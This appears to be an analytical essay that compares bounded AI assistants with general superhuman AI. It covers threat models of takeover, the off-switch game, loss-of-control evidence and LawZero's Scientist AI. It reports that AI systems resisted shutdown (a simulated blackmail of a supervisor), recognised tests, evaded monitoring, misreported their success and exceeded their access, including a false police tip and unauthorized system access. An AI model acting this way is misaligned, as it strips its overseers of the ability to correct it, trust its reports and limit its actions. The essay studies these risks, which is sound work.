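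The more informative part of the model is about discovery. An agent faces a pool of ideas to test, of which a fraction r would lead to progress. With probability β it picks the best idea, and otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking a useful idea is therefore β + (1 − β)r, and β is Luuk's measure of intelligence. If a cleverer searcher has βh and a less clever one has βl, the cleverer one finds its next useful idea faster by a factor of

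$$M = \frac{\beta_h + (1-\beta_h)\,r}{\beta_l + (1-\beta_l)\,r}$$

Suppose βh is 0.9, βl is 0.1, and one idea in ten is useful. Then M is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. If half the ideas are useful, M falls to about 1.7, because even a poor searcher soon finds a good one. As useful ideas become rarer, M rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Luuk also simulated searchers working through 100 linked hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Across six scenarios, the cleverer searcher finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. Its advantage was smallest when most of the necessary knowledge already existed and there were no added dead ends, and largest when tests were slow and physical, most ideas led nowhere, and no steps needed approval. But even a searcher that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones, mainly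 because each physical test took 100 times as long. In the digital case, requiring approval for some steps cut the cleverer searcher's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. It wasted little time on bad ideas, so the fixed delays made up more of its total time.

The ceiling of 9 comes from the values Luuk chose for the two searchers. If βl is 0.009, the ceiling is 100, and the advantage reached 55 in the simulations. Nobody has measured β for a human scientist or for a machine, so the model doesn't predict how much faster a superhuman researcher would work.

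It also gives every searcher the same tests, requiring the same effort, although a cleverer system might devise tests that require less. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is infected. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. Mixing half of them together, testing the mixture, and repeating this with whichever half contains the infection takes only ten. If better tests cut the effort of testing each idea to a tenth, an advantage of 4.8 would become 48. Luuk discusses automated laboratories and discoveries made by reasoning alone, and replies that limits on control would work in either case. Some tests are also hard to shorten. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

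Luuk accepts one large exception. In purely digital work, an AI can run tests at the speed of a computer, so intelligence can lead to results quickly. This exception covers much of what people worry about, including hacking and a large part of AI research. Slow physical experiments may therefore do little to hold back recursive self-improvement, although training a large model still takes time. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the research priorities from Singapore's conference, report that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

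An intelligent system might also gain control by deceiving an employee or finding a flaw in the software that enforces its limits. Luuk answers that a good system of approvals requires several people or a physical key, so deceiving one person isn't enough. But Luuk concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that gives access to critical authority, and a superintelligence would find it, then limiting what it controls is futile and only alignment is left. Greater intelligence therefore seems likely to bring more power quickly in software, and more slowly where someone has to build or test something.

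### Mistakes that people can't undo

So far people have been able to repair most mistakes by AI systems. Lemkin got his deleted database back, and Replit changed its software so that the same mistake would do less damage. If mistakes remain repairable, developers can learn to build safe superhuman AI the way engineers learned to build safe aircraft, by investigating failures and fixing the causes.

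Pinker also regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against apocalypse, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the dispute. An AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon lose its own electricity. Robbins reports that Alexander expects people to hand that control over to AI. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker criticizes, the AI waits until alignment appears to be solved, and by then it has cured most diseases and ended poverty.

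AI systems' dependence on people protects us only while it lasts, and companies have good commercial reasons to end it by automating factories and power stations. Mistakes also become harder to repair if a system can hide them or resist correction. Both changes could happen gradually. Grace's version of the argument includes a route in which AI systems slowly gain money and influence because they are better than people at getting them. The slow experiments Luuk describes would stretch a physical takeover from weeks to months or years, but the extra time helps only if people notice the problem and act on it.

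### How the claims combine

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most scenarios of this kind "preposterous". He had already objected, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". Long chains of reasoning deserve suspicion, because four independent claims that are each 70 percent likely have only about a 24 percent chance of all being true.

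But 24 percent is within Alexander's range, and it is a terrible risk. To get the combined probability below 1 percent, someone would have to give each claim less than about a 32 percent chance, or be almost certain that one of them is false. None of the objections above justifies that much confidence, though Grace's come closest. The claims aren't really independent either. For example, if a system hides its goals, a bad mismatch is more likely to go unnoticed and harder to correct.

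Robbins reports that Pinker dismisses Alexander's estimates as "moods with decimal points". The criticism is fair, since there is no record of past superintelligences to base an estimate on, but it would also apply to a confident estimate near zero.

### Misuse of limited systems

Most of this argument doesn't apply to bounded assistants as long as their limits hold, because they can't gain much power of their own. But people can use them to do harm. Drexler warns that advanced AI services could empower people with bad intentions, and that a service that helps one person may threaten another.

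Bengio and colleagues report that misuse is already rising steeply, particularly for cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. AI now outperforms experts with doctorates on some tests of skills relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and users can consistently get around the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Once a company has released such a model, it can't recall the copies.

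None of these harms needs general superhuman ability, and requiring the user's approval doesn't prevent them when the user is the criminal. The most effective protections against misuse are leaving dangerous knowledge out of the system, checking who is using it, and building defenses outside it, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

General superhuman AI could give the same people much more dangerous abilities. If its developers had made it trustworthy, it could also refuse to help attackers and could find them faster.

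### Dependence and persuasion

People who let an assistant do a task for them may forget how to do it, or never learn. The customer support workers kept some of their improvement when their tool was down, but they had read each suggestion and decided whether to use it. Someone who only receives a finished result gets less practice.

Loss of skill is a particular problem for bounded assistants because their safety often depends on a person checking their work. A new manager who has only approved the office assistant's emails, and never written similar ones, may miss a sentence that gives away a negotiating position, so that requiring the manager's approval no longer prevents the mistake. General superhuman AI would probably make people more dependent, since they would have even less reason to practice and be less able to check the results.

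An assistant can also harm its user by being too pleasant. Drexler points out that companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to make messages appealing without regard to truth. He expects advanced systems to have "enormous scope" to please the people they harm. Bengio and colleagues worry about assistants that affirm and reinforce a user's harmful beliefs. They want developers to test the effects on mental health in real-world trials and release products gradually, as drug companies do.

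Limits on spending and permissions don't address this problem, because the assistant only talks. Drexler suggests changing what developers reward. Suppose they train a financial adviser on how well its clients do. Training then rewards the adviser for steering clients toward whatever it predicts will work, using any persuasion that succeeds. If developers instead reward it for predicting how each option would turn out if the client chose it, it gains nothing by influencing the choice. A company that earns more the longer people talk to its assistant still has little reason to make the assistant less charming, and Drexler concedes that competition may favor products with more seductive messages.

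### Who owns the assistants

The developer of a bounded assistant can decide whom it obeys. If one company's assistant advises 500 million people on one decision each, the company can change five million decisions by biasing the advice enough to sway one person in a hundred, while each person sees only a reasonable suggestion.

Governments could gain even more from obedient assistants. Even a dictator needs officials, police officers and soldiers, and some of them refuse orders, leak documents or work slowly. A large number of obedient assistants could do much of the officials' work without that resistance. Luuk's formula fits this case well, because control can have large effects even without much intelligence. The risk grows as developers get better at making AI do exactly what its owner wants.

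Several competing providers would help, and so would models that people can run on their own computers. But models that anyone can download are the hardest to protect against misuse, so reducing one risk this way can increase the risk of misuse.

General superhuman AI would concentrate power further. Its owners might be able to outcompete or overpower everyone else if they could control it, but without that control, the AI itself would hold the power.

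### Many limited systems at once

Systems that are safe on their own can cause harm when they interact. Suppose two online shops let assistants set the price of a rare book. The first shop's assistant always charges 1 percent less than the second shop. The second shop has no copy and would have to buy one from the first, so its assistant charges 25 percent more than the first. If both update once a day, the price rises by about 24 percent a day without either assistant breaking a rule, and a $20 book costs about $12,000 after 30 days.

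An absurd price for a book hurts nobody, but the same kind of loop could affect the price of food, housing or shares. Copies of one assistant can also make the same mistake at the same time. If a million of them read a false report that a bank is failing and advise their users to withdraw their savings, they could make it fail.

Drexler worries that linked services could start to behave like a single agent that nobody designed. One service might find profitable opportunities, another might write plans, and a third might buy computing time, so that together they pursue money in an open-ended way. He thinks the conditions for avoiding this need further study. Bengio and colleagues report that practices for managing many agents together are less mature than some of those for managing one.

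Limiting the effects of each bounded assistant doesn't limit their combined effects. General superhuman systems could interact badly too. A single system that ran everything might avoid this problem, but it would concentrate all power in one place.

### Dangers that assistants can't remove

If we stop at bounded assistants, we also give up whatever protection a superhuman system could provide. Davis quotes Bostrom's view that superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and pandemics. In Bostrom's view, a superintelligence in sole charge of the world would also end wars and technology races. Davis calls these benefits "messianic" and doubts that intelligence alone could produce them.

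Limited systems could help with some of these dangers, for example by designing vaccines or tracking asteroids, so only the remaining risk counts against them. Suppose that risk is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that civilization collapses. Thirty years without superhuman help would then carry about a 3 percent risk of collapse. If waiting lowered the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by a few percentage points, it would be worthwhile for someone who thinks that chance is one in five today, but someone who thinks it is only one in 1,000 would have too little to gain.

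The trade-off changes if someone else builds general superhuman AI in the meantime, perhaps in a race between countries. Drexler hopes that advanced services could help people manage dangerous agents, but he also warns that these services could help someone build such agents.

The table below compares each aim with a world in which AI stays roughly as it is now. The entries are judgments based on the arguments above and on the assumption that the limits on bounded assistants mostly hold.

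| Risk | General superhuman AI | Bounded assistants |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control from people | Raises, possibly by a lot | Leaves nearly alone |
| Criminals and terrorists misuse AI | Raises, unless the system reliably refuses and helps defenders | Raises |
| People lose skills and depend on AI | Raises | Raises, and weakens human checks |
| AI products manipulate or addict users | Raises, with stronger persuasion | Raises, unless developers reward accuracy over appeal |
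| A few owners gain too much power | Raises most, if the owners can control it | Raises, less so with many providers |
| Many systems interact badly | Raises, unless one system runs everything | Raises |
| Pandemics and asteroid impacts | Lowers, if it works as intended | Lowers somewhat |
| Supervolcanoes | May lower | Leaves alone |

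## Whether people could keep control

To keep control of an AI system, people need to be able to tell it what they want, foresee what it will do, stop it, and correct the results afterwards. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) uses "control" more narrowly, for preventing failures, and treats detecting and repairing them mostly as oversight. The broader meaning suits this comparison better, because people can tolerate a system's mistakes if they can find and undo them in time.

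### How the four abilities change

More capable systems are easier to instruct, as current models' grasp of Davis's plain-English rule shows. Generality makes instruction harder, because a system that takes on every kind of task will meet more situations that its user never thought to mention. Autonomy makes misunderstandings more harmful, because the system acts on them before the user sees a draft.

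*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) starts from Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between systems that follow orders literally and systems that work out what people mean. Literal obedience is unsafe and sometimes impossible, as with the order "Disobey my orders." An assistant with common sense is easier to instruct, but somewhat harder to predict because it is free to interpret its orders.

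Greater capability also makes a system harder to predict. Nobody can predict each of Stockfish's moves without playing about as well as Stockfish, although anyone can predict that it will beat them. People can predict outcomes this way for a superhuman system only if they are right about its goal. A general system gives developers far more situations to test, and an autonomous one takes many steps in a row. If developers could predict each step with 99 percent reliability, and the errors were independent, a run of 100 steps would go as expected only about 37 percent of the time.

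Mateusz's proposal requires that people be able to interrupt bounded systems. Interruption depends on people noticing a problem in time, and a very capable system may finish before anyone notices or hide the problem. A general system may be running a business's payroll, phones and stockroom, so switching it off would close the business. An autonomous system has no approval step at which a person would naturally check its work.

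Superhuman capability could make a mistake harder to correct, by causing damage that nobody understands, or easier, by helping with repairs. Generality lets one mistake spread across many fields, and autonomy gives the system more time to build on it. Autonomy is the most consistently harmful of the three dimensions because it weakens all four abilities.

### The off switch

Davis thinks stopping a machine is easy. He would hide a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a signal. He considers this "very easily done" because people build the robots. He would also leave power grids and nuclear weapons to conventional programs that engineers understand well. He concedes that someone foolish or malicious could give a superintelligence control of its own off switch, and he doesn't object to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence.

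His device would probably work on a robot in a laboratory. A software agent is harder to stop this way because it can run in any data center that has a copy of the model, and cutting power to one building stops only the copies there.

The more serious reply is that instrumental convergence may give a system a reason to prevent people from using the off switch. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot doesn't have to reach the switch, because it can influence the person who would press it. In a simulation Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid a shutdown. A more persuasive system might not need threats. It could keep the supervisor from seeing any reason to press the switch, or become so useful that people wouldn't want to turn it off.

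In a 1951 radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Davis is right that engineers can build an off switch, but people would still have to recognize when to use it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would leave its off switch alone without anyone forcing it to. In their game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

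Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.3 probability of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

$$0.7(10) + 0.3(-10) = 4$$

A person who never errs would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Deferring to that person is worth 0.7(10) + 0.3(0) = 7, so the robot does better by keeping the switch working. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

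$$0.7(1-e)(10) + 0.3\,e(-10) = 7 - 10e$$

This is more than 4 only while e is below 0.3, which is also the chance that the action is harmful. The match is no coincidence. Deferring helps when the person stops a harmful action and hurts when the person stops a good one. If h is the chance of harm, and the stakes are equal on both sides, deferring beats acting when

$$h(1-e) > (1-h)\,e, \quad \text{that is, when } e < h$$

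A more confident robot therefore has less reason to defer. One that puts the chance of harm at 1 percent will override a person who errs 2 percent of the time. (If h is above one half, the robot wouldn't act on its own anyway, and it compares deferring with switching itself off.)

Unequal stakes change how often a person can err before deferring to them stops being the better choice. Suppose the robot assigns a 99 percent chance that an action is worth +10 and a 1 percent chance that it is worth −500. If the person misjudges the action with probability e, the expected value is 4.9 for acting and 9.9 − 14.9e for deferring, so deferring is better until the person errs about 34 percent of the time. Even a confident system can have good reason to defer, provided it assigns some probability to rare disasters and gives their harm enough weight.

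Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational and the robot has any real doubt about whether the action is good, deferring is always best. If the robot has no doubt, deferring is best only if the person is perfectly rational. They also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

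$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term reflects the robot's uncertainty and how closely the person's choices follow the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later argued that these assumptions are usually unrealistic and solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

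### What the game implies for each aim

A bounded assistant mostly works on tasks whose results the user can judge well. If the office assistant thinks a payment has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and the manager errs 5 percent of the time, the assistant has a clear reason to ask the manager. Its designers don't have to rely on that calculation, because the bank holds each payment for 24 hours whatever the assistant concludes.

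A general superhuman system is likely to lower h, because it will be more confident, and raise e, because its plans will be harder for people to judge. Both changes weaken the case for deferring to people. Suppose the superhuman planner estimates a 2 percent chance that moving the mother into care is a mistake, and a 25 percent chance that the daughter will misjudge the plan. If a good move is worth +10 and a mistaken one −10, acting has an expected value of 9.6 and deferring has an expected value of 7.3.

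If the planner's estimates are right, overruling the daughter is better for the family. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But if the true chance of a mistake is 40 percent, acting is worth only 2 and deferring is worth 3.5. The planner still acts because it uses its own estimate, and the daughter can't tell whether that estimate is right.

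Designers can't solve this by making the system doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justified produced less value. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a general system has a great many. The researchers conclude that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

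The game also leaves out some of the hardest parts of the problem. Its robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, so uncertainty about what that is gives it a reason to defer to them. A system with some other goal could be just as uncertain about what people want but have no reason to defer. The game has only one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. People may also know much less than the system does about its situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who can't see everything.

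The game shows that accepting an off switch can be rational, which Russell's coffee robot might make us doubt. It doesn't show that training will produce a system that reasons this way.

### The October 2026 assessment

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues rated 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

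| Property | What the AI would do | Studies | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plan and act independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copy itself and keep the copies running | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursue a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Change people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploit flaws in how training scores it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
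| Self-preservation | Resist being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Know what it is and when it is in a test | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Mislead people to get what it wants | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Some studies count toward more than one property. "Weakly plausible" means that the evidence supports the property but has serious weaknesses. It isn't an estimate of probability. No study got the top rating for whether its results would hold in real use. In one of the two shutdown studies, for example, the scenario left a harmful act as the model's only way to protect its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given.

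The judgments depend on how strict the raters are. Under stricter scoring, only strategic deception stays weakly plausible, while more generous scoring makes both it and agency highly plausible. The researchers found only weak support overall, which is notable because three of the six, including the first two listed, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking results.

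The larger problem is that the assessment only covers models released up to mid-2025, and at least one of its judgments now looks out of date. Anthropic audits its newer models for cases where a model treats its situation as a test and lets that shape a real choice. The audits found such cases in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with the assessment's rating of "weakly implausible" for situational awareness, although the audits rely on an AI judge's reading of the model's internal states.

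Developers use tests to predict how a system will behave, so it matters whether the system can tell it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, and giving it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. It is reassuring that the models behaved better in real use, but the same tests could make the next model look safer than it is.

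*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) avoids the problem of artificial scenarios by studying 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously misrepresented their success in about the same share. Some added code to the main version of a program without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. None of this amounts to taking control from people, but at these rates a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would see about 20 cases of each kind daily.

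Uuk and colleagues also leave out what they call passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to a system because they trust it or fear falling behind competitors, until they can no longer follow what it does. This can happen without the system deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown, and ordinary assistants could contribute to it.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behavior by Claude models on real websites and servers. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all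 internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't say how many incidents it found or what share of runs had them, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model about a year old when the report came out, had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page gave no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, already marked as spam.

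Anthropic had told its Claude model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), but a person with common sense wouldn't have needed that rule.

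Testing hadn't predicted the behavior either. The Jerusalem Post reports that Haiku 4.5 was the first Claude model with a perfect score on Anthropic's tests for blackmail and similar misconduct. But Anthropic warned in the model's documentation, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Haiku 4.5 often recognized these tests, so its behavior in them might not represent what it would do in a real emergency. Tests of extreme misconduct, such as attempted murder, also reveal little about how a model will handle a web form.

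Stopping the model would have been easy, but nobody noticed in time. The correction came nearly three months late, and the delay did little harm only because the site had marked the tip as spam. People therefore fell short on all four parts of control with a model far weaker than the best models of 2026, so a model's low ability doesn't guarantee that people can control it.

Low ability did limit the damage. A stronger model might have made up a convincing witness statement that detectives spent weeks checking. Anthropic's worst incidents of the summer involved much stronger models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model, among others, gained unauthorized access to real systems. The circumstances also differed, because those models were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment that was still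 connected to the internet due to a misunderstanding. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete its task.

Software outside the model that blocked it from submitting forms would have prevented the false tip, whatever the model understood. Anthropic first responded with a limit of this kind, cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring catches such behavior. A bounded assistant's weak abilities can make each mistake smaller, but control has to come from permissions and from people who check what it did.

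### Control Inversion

Aguirre thinks no such arrangement would work for superintelligence. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligent agents would take power from people instead of giving it to them. By his definition, people have meaningful control only if they can understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He considers such control over superintelligence essentially unattainable.

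One argument is that people would be competing for control with a general superhuman AI that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and would eventually lose whatever control they started with.

Aguirre doesn't think even perfect alignment would keep people in control, and differences in speed show why it might not. Suppose an aligned system works 1,000 times as fast as a person. In the hour that a manager spends reading its report, it does about six months of full-time work. By the time the manager objects to something in the report, the system has already built a great deal on it. The system may be doing exactly what the manager would want, but the manager isn't directing it.

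The incentives around AGI also make control harder to keep. *Keep the Future Human* points out that many of the people building AGI are driven by money or power, and it predicts that on the current path "we will lose control of it". A company that slows its system down so that managers can keep up may lose to one that doesn't.

The strongest objection is that a superhuman system could accept human control. Aguirre's first reason assumes that the system would resist. The robot in the off-switch game keeps its switch working because it expects the person's decision to improve the result. If developers could build a superhuman system that supported human correction, its abilities would help people control it. It could warn them about its own likely mistakes and explain its plans in terms they could follow.

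This objection refutes the claim that control is impossible in principle, but it gives little reason to expect that people could control the systems companies are likely to build. Whether the robot defers depends on its having the right goal and a realistic view of its own errors, and nobody yet knows how to confirm either in a system that can tell when it is being tested.

The problem of speed is easier to avoid, because it comes mainly from autonomy. A superhuman system that answers a question and then waits leaves the next decision to a person, however fast it works. That person may still struggle to judge the answer. Patients face a similar problem when they consent to an operation they don't fully understand, but they can ask a second surgeon and look up the first one's record. People using a general superhuman system might have no independent system of equal ability to consult. Weaker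 AI systems, perhaps including the "Scientist AI" that Bengio has proposed as a safeguard, could help to check stronger ones, but they might miss what a stronger system hides.

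## Designs that seek superhuman ability within limits

Several researchers and companies have proposed ways to build AI with superhuman ability while limiting something else, such as its goals, breadth or freedom to act. Some of these proposals limit the AI less than their names suggest.

### Comprehensive AI services

In 2019, Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, a collection of services that would be superhuman as a whole and would come to cover nearly every task people want done. One service would develop new ones, so a hospital that needed a tool for reading a new kind of scan could have one built. Drexler regards this flexible collection as a form of general intelligence, even though no single system in it does everything.

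The limits apply to each service, which delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Drexler also argues that strong optimization can make a service safer. If a scheduling service loses points for every minute of computing and every side effect, its best option is to finish the schedule and stop. This works only for side effects that the score covers.

The services divide up work that a single agent would do internally. Some propose plans, others look for flaws, and people choose among the plans. Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion if the services differ in knowledge and role, compete with each other, and keep no memory of past dealings. If five critics each miss a dangerous flaw one time in five, and their misses are independent, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. If the critics are copies of one model, they might all miss it one time in five, which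 is a real concern while three companies supply the strongest models.

Recursive self-improvement can happen in this design without any system rewriting itself, because services that do AI research build better services. People can monitor and guide the process without being part of its fastest loop.

Drexler's most disputed claim is that general agents offer no compelling value beyond what a collection of AI services provides. He argues that people value AI for its services, and that a general agent would need the same abilities as the collection, only organized in a way that is harder to inspect and check.

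That seems right about abilities, but it underrates coordination. Someone has to decide which service to call, notice when a result doesn't answer the question, and change the plan. If a software project needs 600 such decisions and a person spends ten minutes on each, the decisions take 100 hours. An agent might make them all in an afternoon, and many customers would pay for that.

A coordinating service could save the same amount of time, but it would bring back the danger that linked services start to behave like one agent. Drexler replies that a system of many competing services need not pursue any single goal, even if each service has one. But he accepts that a drive toward resources and survival can arise across the system, since the services that attract the most use will tend to spread. His reply is convincing for a market of independent services, but much less so when one program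 directs them all toward a distant goal or when someone asks the development service to build an agent.

After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler revisited the proposal. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to fill focused roles. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that language models could readily play the part of a dangerous one. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent is more valuable or safer than an equally capable group of task-focused systems. Today's teams of AI agents look a little like his proposal, but match it only if each agent has a bounded job.

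### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can affect the world. It aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Scientist AI would have a superhuman understanding of the world, which could extend to any subject, but it would have no preference about what happens.

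Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe its two main parts. The Explainer proposes possible explanations, and the Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor can answer a question directly. It can also judge how likely each explanation is, and how likely the answer would be if that explanation were true, and then take an average. With one possible explanation z, the probability of X is

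$$P(X) = P(z)\,P(X \mid z) + P(\text{not } z)\,P(X \mid \text{not } z)$$

Suppose X is the claim that a factory's smoke is causing asthma nearby, and z is the claim that its filters failed. If z has a probability of 0.4, and X has a probability of 0.8 with failed filters and 0.2 with working ones, the weighted average for X is 0.44. If the Predictor's direct answer was 0.2, training penalizes the inconsistency. The explanation also gives the user a specific claim to check, that the filters failed.

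Scientist AI's training is meant to keep it from acquiring goals. Ordinary language models learn by predicting human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals and sometimes lying. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a particular author wrote a claim, with the truth of the claim left as a separate unknown. The system would then learn to explain what people say without imitating them.

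The second feature is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. If developers rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, it could do well by forecasting a fuel shortage, because the forecast might cause panic buying and so create the shortage. Scientist AI would gain nothing from causing the shortage. But a forecast of "no shortage" might also come true if published, so either forecast could prove accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to explicit rules, in software that people can audit. People still have to write those rules, and the rules will favor some outcomes over others.

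The Predictor could also check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and the surrounding software would block the patch if the risk were too far above that of doing nothing. Suppose the chance of an outage is 4 percent with the patch and 1 percent without it. A rule that blocks any action that more than doubles the risk would block the patch. But if leaving the flaw open gives attackers a 5 percent chance of causing the same outage, the patch is safer. The check therefore depends on good estimates for both options, which is one reason to combine it with the independent verification and operational controls that *AI Safety* recommends.

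### How far the safety proof goes

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most

$$C \times R$$

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

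They argue that R is tiny because a major disaster would require the Predictor to give many false assurances of safety that all fit together, and very few possible Predictors would do that by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Neither claim is based on measurement, and the one about C seems less secure because a Predictor that forecasts the behavior of liars must represent deception in some detail. This may make training more likely to produce coordinated false answers by accident, but how much more likely is unclear.

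The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents that people build on top of one. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, a problem they solve only in part. They specify what converting the training data must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

### What LawZero has built and measured

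LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hadn't settled on a final product, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. It will use the money for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership, according to Soltys (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

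In one of LawZero's published experiments, researchers disturbed the internal activity of other developers' models while they read a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence had been disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish dropout, which developers have used during training, from random noise, which developers sometimes add when a model is in use. LawZero raises the possibility that a model could use such signs to detect that it is in training. That possibility is a reason to want a system with no stake in the outcome of its training, but the experiment didn't test whether Scientist AI would be one.

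In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether ordinary models already give the consistent probabilities that Scientist AI is supposed to learn. He asked seven models for a direct answer and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. In some items, the model had to judge from a news source's track record whether the source was careful.

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. More reasoning didn't seem to help. GLM 5.3 wrote about 6,700 tokens of reasoning per answer and was less consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote 400.

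The best ordinary models therefore already have some of the consistency that LawZero wants, without its training method. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Even where GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers nearly agreed, the average error in its direct answer was equivalent to about six percentage points near the middle of the scale. Consistency is also weak evidence about a system's goals, since a system could mislead people consistently.

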